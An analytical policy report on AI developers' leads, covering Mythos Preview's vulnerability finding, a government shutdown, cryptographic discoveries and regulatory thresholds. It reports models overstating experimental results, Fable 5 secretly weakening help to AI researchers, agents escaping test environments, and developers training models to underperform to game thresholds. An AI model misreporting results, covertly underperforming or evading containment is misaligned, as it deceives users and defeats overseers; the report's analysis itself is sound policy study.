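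In another test that month, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that performed as well as a recent one devised by humans, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

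The two tests' results are compatible, because a model can be good at choosing the next experiment without being able to devise an important new method. Epoch AI's result suggests that people still supplied some of the most valuable ideas, and followers can hire people or copy their ideas. That result is evidence against full automation at the time, but it doesn't measure the gap between developers either.

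### What would separate the two views

A lag that stays constant in time can still grow in points. If progress became twice as fast, a follower six months behind would have to cut its lag to three months to stay the same number of points behind.

Public scores show no clear sign of a growing gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 6.5 to 7.6 points behind the best model at its release in April 2026, depending on the version of the index, and Kimi K3 was about five points behind in July. This comparison covers only one developer, has sizeable margins of error, and leaves out unreleased models, where a compounding lead would appear first.

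Comparing two developers' best internal models over several generations would best show whether having better AI for research widens a lead. Both developers would need similar amounts of compute, because a company with more chips could pull ahead without any help from self-improvement. The comparison would also need private tests on which neither model scored close to the maximum. If the gap kept growing, the leader's AI would probably be extending its lead, but if the follower kept catching up, the lead would be fading, however fast both were improving.

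Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious pair to compare, if their compute is close enough. METR has worked inside both companies, but it would need their permission to run the same tests on their unreleased models and publish the difference in results.

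## What recent leads have given their holders

In 2026, leads of a few months let Anthropic and OpenAI decide who would get dangerous new abilities first and how much the public would learn about them. They did not decide alone, because the US government intervened several times and, in two of the three cases below, a rival had a similar ability at about the same time or soon after.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

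Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't know about) and at writing exploits for them. In a few weeks Anthropic used it to find thousands of these vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

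When Anthropic published its results, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of these flaws. The company therefore had a list of thousands of ways to break into other people's computers, and an attacker with the same list could have done a lot of damage.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview for defence by letting roughly 50 organisations search their own code for flaws with it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although Google competes with Anthropic. By 2 June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 more organisations to the programme.

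Choosing the partners gave Anthropic influence, because companies in the programme could repair their software before attackers had a similar model, while others had to wait or use weaker tools. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 flaws in Firefox, which suggests that the earlier search missed some, although some of the 81 may have been in newer code. Defenders probably need access to each new generation of models, not just one period of early access.

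The exact length of Anthropic's lead is uncertain. On the day it announced Mythos Preview, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. If the source was right, the lead lasted only weeks after the announcement, though Anthropic had been holding the model back since February. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by 1 September, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a model, Astra, that reached the "critical" level on OpenAI's own cybersecurity scale.

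By November the two companies' specialised models had similar scores on one cybersecurity benchmark. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 61.7% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but the companies used different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence that the models were equally capable. Anthropic's less specialised Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, so the company's cheaper tier had overtaken a restricted model from earlier in the year. Chinese developers were further behind. In July, Kimi K3 was still much worse than the leading US models at writing exploits.

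### The government's power over access

Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government when it announced Mythos Preview. It had refused to sell AI to the Pentagon "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
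| Early March | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| Mid-April | The White House and Anthropic discuss using it in government |
| Late April | The White House opposes access for about 70 more organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
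| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the remaining controls |

The lead gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Some Trump administration officials negotiated for access to Anthropic's Mythos model while others were still trying to blacklist the company (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the blacklisting (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

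At the same time, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a wider release. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and compute. Five weeks later Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as it had planned in April, so the objection at most delayed the expansion.

The June order was much stronger. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Anthropic complied even though it thought the order unjustified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases.

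The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the government shut down a leading model over an ability that wasn't part of its lead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, and others can repeat the test on the public ones.

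Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon. Publicising a lead in a dangerous capability may win a company customers and attention, but also gives a government reasons to intervene.

Anthropic got its models back after 18 days. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly without telling the public.

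### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and have not published their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the dates of the discoveries.

The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software update can't repair them. Organisations have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of different algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies say that the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and that the public faces no immediate threat.

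Outsiders have some confirmation of the discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse had learned of it from the United States through classified channels and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

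The companies knew about a weakness in the encryption that protects people's messages. VandeHei reports that they have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. Their advantage over others was therefore mainly advance knowledge, which let them start protecting their own systems early and gave them a say in when everyone else would be warned.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them carried much less risk.

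The separate discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that neither had a lasting exclusive advantage. If either company had kept its finding secret to use later, the other could still have warned the government. VandeHei reports that Google had also made faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, though less progress than the other two. Models at this level seem able to find such weaknesses when skilled researchers point them at the problem.

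The discoveries may not have been very close together, though. VandeHei dates the private talks with the government only to the summer, so one company could have been several months ahead of the other.

They also do not show that a Chinese developer could do the same now. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models, a lot of compute and access to much the same published mathematics. A developer seven months behind them might need at least seven more months to do it. The United States could therefore have an advantage over China that neither company has over the other.

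That advantage would be harder to keep if two companies held the secret. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of having its method stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. US intelligence officials worry that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei. The public warning also helps rivals a little, because they now know there is something to find.

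The government had less power over this research than it had in June, or chose to use less of it. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the research and that it's unclear whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets their joint statement as a sign that they are still running such tests. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

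Moving to new algorithms will gradually make the weaknesses less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its timetable, under which the most important systems must move by the end of 2030. But new algorithms can't protect data that someone has already copied. Intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. An agency with such an archive could gain more from the discovery than the companies that made it.

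### Fable 5 and AI research

Anthropic used Fable 5 to limit what other AI developers could do. When it released the model on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card, a safety document, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people building frontier language models, without notifying them. Other sensitive requests, such as those about hacking, visibly went to a weaker model, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

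The restriction covered work such as building systems for training models across many chips and designing those chips. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* gives the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On those figures, an affected organisation with average traffic would have received weakened answers to about 30% of its requests, and heavier users to a smaller share.

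Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that the company was still using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. OpenAI and Google had strong models of their own, so the restriction probably mattered most to academics and open-source developers, who didn't. One of them, Nathan Lambert, called the hidden limits "appalling".

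Within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. The company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weak points, and that a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

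The hidden version was closer to control than anything else Anthropic did with its models that year, though on a very small scale. A customer who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened can't refuse it or take the work to a rival. The critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Their success is good evidence that public pressure can change disclosed policies, but it is weak evidence about secret ones. The pressure also changed only how the restriction worked, since Anthropic could still refuse to help with the same research.

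### Economic effects

The measured economic gains to the United States as a whole are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That is roughly $90 billion a year in an economy of about $31 trillion, the size implied by JPMorganChase's figures for AI spending. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

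Spending on data centres adds much less to GDP than the amount spent, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $80 billion of that goes on imported chips and machinery, the project directly adds $20 billion to GDP.

Most of this gain also doesn't depend on having the best model, since a country could get it by building data centres and renting them to foreign developers. Productivity would be better evidence of what AI itself adds, but Furman considers the signs of productivity improvement "debatable and not large". Even a clear improvement would not show the value of being ahead, because companies in other countries can buy the same models or use open-weight ones that are a few months older.

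The leading companies have done better than the wider economy. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round before the June order. That valuation is a forecast of future profits, and Kahn points out that the order could make investors doubt whether Anthropic can stay at the frontier. In RAND's model, compounding national income lets a leading country increase its lead. There is little sign of this so far, but the model assumes far more capable AI than exists today.

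### What a larger lead might change

The companies in these cases could choose who used a model first, delay a disclosure or refuse to help a competitor. None of them could stop a rival from developing the same abilities, and Anthropic had to stop selling its product when the government ordered it to.

Some of these limits existed only because the leads were short. If Anthropic had been two years ahead of everyone else, OpenAI would probably not have also found the cryptographic weaknesses, and researchers who disliked the Fable 5 restriction would have had no comparable model to use instead. A longer lead would not automatically reduce the government's legal authority, but officials wanted Mythos Preview enough to negotiate with a company they were trying to blacklist, and they would depend even more on a company that was further ahead.

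The cases also show only what these companies chose to do. In April, Anthropic had a list of thousands of unrepaired software flaws and gave its partners the means to find more. The episode doesn't show what a company that wanted power could have done with that list, or whether the government would have noticed in time to stop it.

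## Thresholds that would trigger intervention

The order that shut down Fable 5 in June followed a chance report from Amazon's researchers. Intervention would depend less on luck with a threshold, which sets in advance the measurement at which a rule takes effect. Existing laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute, while AI companies' safety policies base theirs on capabilities. Some researchers would prefer thresholds based on estimated risk, and a government could also base one on the size of a lead.

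### Training compute

Compute is a practical threshold for legislators because developers know how much a model will use before they train it. Large training runs take planning, so the EU's AI Act can require developers to notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Developers also can't lower the compute figure by making a model underperform on tests.

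| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Notification and management of "systemic risk" |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
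| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours |

Crossing the European compute threshold creates only a presumption, which developers can contest, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to models and order changes. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

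The American laws mainly require disclosure. In California and New York, the heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. New York counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as original training. It will also require these large developers to submit regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The summaries will cover some unreleased models, which comparisons of release dates miss.

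Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to hire one. Congress has not overridden any of these state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a House bill would stop states from adding new duties in three areas, including audits and incident reports, but one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive.

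A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because developers can get more capability from the same compute every year. If better methods made each unit of compute three times as useful each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. A developer could then reach the capability that worried legislators while staying well below the threshold.

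Epoch AI's estimates include several models that a compute threshold would sort badly.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | ECI score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |

The European presumption would apply to the original GPT-4 but not to Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. The American threshold would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which has the higher score. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but only a large error would change this result. GPT-5's exclusion matters less for the American duties that apply to a whole company, because OpenAI would come under them if any one of its models exceeded the threshold.

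Distillation makes it easier to stay under a compute threshold. European guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used for a larger model when determining whether a smaller version of it is a general-purpose model. The bill New York's governor first signed also covered models distilled from frontier models if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The final definition drops this provision and relies on training compute. A distillation clause would be hard to apply to a developer that copied a rival's model through fraudulent accounts, because the developer would have to admit the copying and wouldn't know how much compute the rival had used.

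It is also unclear what a compute threshold should track. The EU chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would be affected. But hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years, according to estimates cited by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

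If leading developers use four times as much training compute every year, a threshold meant to single them out has to rise fourfold a year, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall threefold. Starting from 10^25, the two would be at 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, a ratio of 144, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long. The Commission can change its threshold as methods and hardware improve, but it had not done so by late July 2026. California's technology department has to recommend updates to SB 53 every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) reports that the people who designed that law's threshold called it an imperfect starting point.

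Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that compute should only determine which models get at least a minimum of scrutiny, and that tests of dangerous capabilities should count for more at the frontier. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes that models above a compute threshold undergo outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block their release if the results are bad enough. Using compute to choose which models to test seems better than using it to decide which to block. But the threshold would still miss an efficient model like Kimi K2.5 unless legislators set it low, which would mean testing many harmless models.

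### Capability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define capabilities that call for stronger security or limits on deployment. The companies have revised these documents repeatedly, so any quotation from them needs a date.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. Models with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and those with "critical" capability could open up new ones. For AI research, one sign of the critical level is that AI lets the company complete a generation of model improvements in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at AI that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one at AI that could fit about two years of average progress into one year. Google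 DeepMind's September 2025 framework included a threshold for AI that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI improvement at a similar cost.

These thresholds are more closely related than compute to what people are worried about, but they are harder to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times, which includes values on both sides of the "two years in one" threshold. The estimate and the threshold also use slightly different baselines, and the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. Even an evaluator with months of internal access might therefore be unable to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

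Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for the point at which a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI, presents a related difficulty. No company has to make that choice, so an inspector would have to infer what it would choose. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, but the company might still prefer to keep its engineers if they supply the designs and catch the serious mistakes.

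A regulator could use a test score instead. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the ECI that gives more weight to skills used in AI research and includes some private benchmarks to make it harder to game. Measurement error would still matter for models near the limit. If the limit were 170 points and scores had a standard error of 2 points, a model whose true score was 168 would score above it about one time in six.

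A developer's influence over the tests may be a bigger problem than random error. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which companies above certain capability thresholds would undergo regular outside assessments. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI didn't specify the thresholds and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the companies, which would also supply the measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark effectively decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral.

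Expertise is so concentrated in the companies that a regulator will probably need their help. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final decisions to the public body. The threshold's level also affects competition. If it is low and developers must pay for the tests, a start-up could face large costs just as it begins to catch up with the leaders.

California may try to measure automation more directly. A panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Compute used for automation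 is easier to measure than research ability and more relevant than the size of a training run. But algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed limit on it too, since a better model can do more research with the same chips.

### Risk

Two equally capable models may pose different risks, because one developer may have better security or watch its agents more closely. The AI Futures Project would therefore like the government to eventually limit risk rather than capability. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would be the official figure.

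The group's example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Its scenario lasts 18 months and involves three companies, which makes 54 company-months. If the risk is exactly 1% in each, as long as no disaster has happened yet, the total is

1 − 0.99^54 = about 42%

This is close to the 40% that the group thought the United States could reach while staying ahead of China. It is also far more risk than other industries allow. The US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the harm would be far greater than that of a plane crash. Keeping the total to 10% with the same companies and period would require a limit of about 0.2% a month.

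A limit on each company's risk also does not cap the total risk. At 1% a month for 18 months, the total is about 17% with one company and 66% with six. To keep the total from rising, a regulator would have to tighten every company's limit whenever another developer reached the frontier.

Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because a company could meet one by becoming safer instead of slowing down. It might use a method that needs ten times as much compute but leaves the model's reasoning easier to inspect. If it caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, it would have a strong reason to stop using that model immediately. Neither step would help the company comply with a limit on compute or capability.

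Everything depends on whether the estimates are any good. Small errors per month have large effects over the whole period.

| True risk per company per month | Calculation | Total risk | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 − 0.997^54 | 15% | 85% |
| 1% | 1 − 0.99^54 | 42% | 58% |
| 3% | 1 − 0.97^54 | 81% | 19% |

An assessor who put the risk at 1% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and experience would not reveal the error. After 18 months without a disaster, the evidence would favour 0.3% over 3% by only about 4.5 to 1, and by then the dangerous period would be over. Aircraft engineers can work from measured failure rates of parts and millions of flights, but AI assessors have no comparable data for a disaster that hasn't happened before.

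The AI Futures Project admits that current outside reviews fall short of what it wants, and notes that METR's risk report on frontier developers contains no numerical risk estimates. There is little reason to think anyone can now tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 1%. Assessors might still reliably notice that one company was much more careless than another, or that a company's risk had risen sharply. A rule could use these comparisons without treating the percentages as precise.

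They would also have to agree on what they were estimating. An AI takeover could be defined as beginning when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only once AI has killed more than a billion people. The group prefers an early definition, because a government may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one is met. But early definitions are vaguer and harder to agree on.

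The group acknowledges that the system could be abused. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a government could punish a company it disliked by finding its operations too risky. Bias in such a judgement would be hard to prove, whereas a limit on compute applies equally to everyone. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes government abuse a realistic worry in the United States.

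Some laws are triggered by harm rather than by forecasts. California requires developers to report incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold that would cover this year's escapes by AI agents from their test environments, and Newsom's panel has recommended wider reporting within 48 hours. Such reports could warn of worse incidents to come, but a trigger that requires a disaster to happen first is no use if the disaster is irreversible.

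### The lead itself

None of these laws is triggered by a developer's lead over its competitors. The EU's comes closest, because its definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard is relative, but it doesn't measure how far ahead a developer is, so a company a year ahead of everyone else has the same duties as one that has only just caught up with the frontier.

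Company policies mention rivals mostly as a reason to relax safeguards. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the reduction publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed a similar reduction if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

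In February 2026 Anthropic promised in a new policy to delay development if its leaders both believed the company was ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to a lead threshold, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions are met.

These clauses are sensible in that, if a reckless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back its own may lose influence without making anyone safer. But they are least reliable when the race is close. Anthropic and OpenAI are now about level, so each could honestly conclude that it isn't clearly ahead, and a promise to slow down only when ahead would bind neither.

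The AI Futures Project would let the US lead affect a government's rule as well. It suggests relaxing the risk limit if China sped up and tightening it if China adopted similar regulation. Errors in measuring the lead would then be more serious, because they could change how much danger the rule allowed.

### How often a lead threshold would be wrong

Suppose a law took effect whenever one developer's best model was at least 7 ECI points ahead of its closest rival's. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of six months. Suppose also that each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, that the errors are independent and that they follow the usual bell curve. The standard error of the gap is

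√(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points

A true lead of four months is worth 4.67 points, so the rule would act on it by mistake if errors added at least 2.33 points, or 0.82 standard errors. The chance of that is about 20%. The rule is equally likely to miss a true lead of eight months, which is worth 9.33 points, because errors would have to subtract more than 2.33 points.

| True lead | Points | Chance that the rule acts |
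|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 5% |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 20% |
| 6 months | 7 | 50% |
| 8 months | 9.3 | 80% |
| 10 months | 11.7 | 95% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 9 points, a four-month lead would trigger intervention 6% of the time, but an eight-month lead would fail to trigger it 45% of the time.

In practice, the two models' errors are correlated. Errors from tests that both models took partly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to 2 points and each mistake in the example happens about 12% of the time. But the choice of tests can also favour one developer over the other, which pushes the errors in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.5, each mistake happens 25% of the time.

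Testing more often can make false alarms more or less likely, depending on the rule. If a regulator tested both models every month and acted the first time the measured gap reached 7 points, a steady four-month lead would have about a 75% chance of triggering the rule within six months, assuming each month's errors are independent. Acting on the average of the six results would reduce this to about 2%. However, part of the error comes from the choice of benchmarks in the index, and repeating the same benchmarks doesn't remove it. Waiting six months for an average is also slow if the rule is meant to catch a fast-growing lead.

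Whether such a rule triggers intervention could depend on which version of the index it uses. At its release, Kimi K2.6 was 6.5 points behind the best US model on one version and 7.6 points behind on another, so a 7-point threshold for the gap between the US and China would have triggered intervention under only one version.

The threshold's effect would also depend on whether the law stated it in points or in months. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, a 7-point lead would equal only three months of progress, and a six-month threshold would allow a lead of 14 points.

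A leader could avoid the rule by not releasing its best model or by training it to underperform. If a company with a true eight-month lead lowered its score by 3 points, its chance of triggering the rule would fall from 80% to 41%.

A lead threshold also gives the follower a reason to cheat, which none of the other thresholds does. If the law restricts whoever is too far ahead, a company in second place can get its rival restricted by looking worse than it is. A follower really four months behind could lower its own score by 3 points and raise the chance of intervention against the leader from 20% to 59%. It could do the same by delaying the release of a better model. The regulator would therefore need access to both companies' unreleased models, even if the law restricted only the leader.

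## Rules on speed and compute and their effect on the gap

Most proposed limits on US developers would shrink the US lead over China, but by less than they delay American AI, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Export controls, by contrast, widen the lead.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of how quickly China could catch up gives a rough way to compare the rules. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China would need 12 months to draw level after a complete US halt. Chinese developers would then make 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58, months of progress in each month of the halt. If a smaller delay affects them in proportion, a rule that sets US developers back by D months costs them

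0.58 × D

months of their lead. The results are only approximate.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, its researchers can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait but must use an older one for capabilities research. Amodei also wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first and lets a government agency lengthen the wait.

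A wait slows recursive self-improvement because it delays when each new model starts helping to build the next one. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay. These assume the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The last column uses the formula above and assumes all US developers wait.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | US lead lost by the later date |
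|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 2 to 3 months |

The figures for the longer wait are also based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. A law with exceptions would reduce the lead less but also provide less time.

The 14-day wait currently binds only Anthropic, so it mainly affects Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google. A delay of two to four weeks matters between companies that can catch up within eight days of a release. A law would make Anthropic's competitors wait too. It might still help a follower, because Amodei's proposed wait covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer that only matched the best existing model might not have to wait.

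Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which would shorten the US lead by a day or two. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the later training run can include their improvements. Both assessments could be right, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model and still be almost as capable a year later as it would have been without the delay.

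The postponement might even help preserve the lead. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that work stopped someone from stealing a model's weights, it would preserve far more of the lead than the delay gave up.

Outsiders can't easily check either commitment. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will monitor the 14 days. The evidence for the postponement is a little better, because the company also disclosed it in a stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

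If US developers withheld each finished model from the public for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or widen. On public test scores, the US lead would appear to shrink at first. Unless a waiting period also applied to internal use, the companies' own researchers could keep using the withheld models, which would increase their advantage over everyone outside.

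### Fixed shares of compute

The AI Futures Project has also proposed limits on how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the companies publish, which would leave no more than 5% for making models more capable. The companies could still earn money from their existing models.

The publication requirement exists because a regulator would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. If a company used the 25% to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, allowing exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and moving to 25% once the arrangement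 works.

The group names several loopholes. A company could have a customer generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of what its customers did. The group would ban both. Even if all compute had to go to customers, which would amount to a pause, companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

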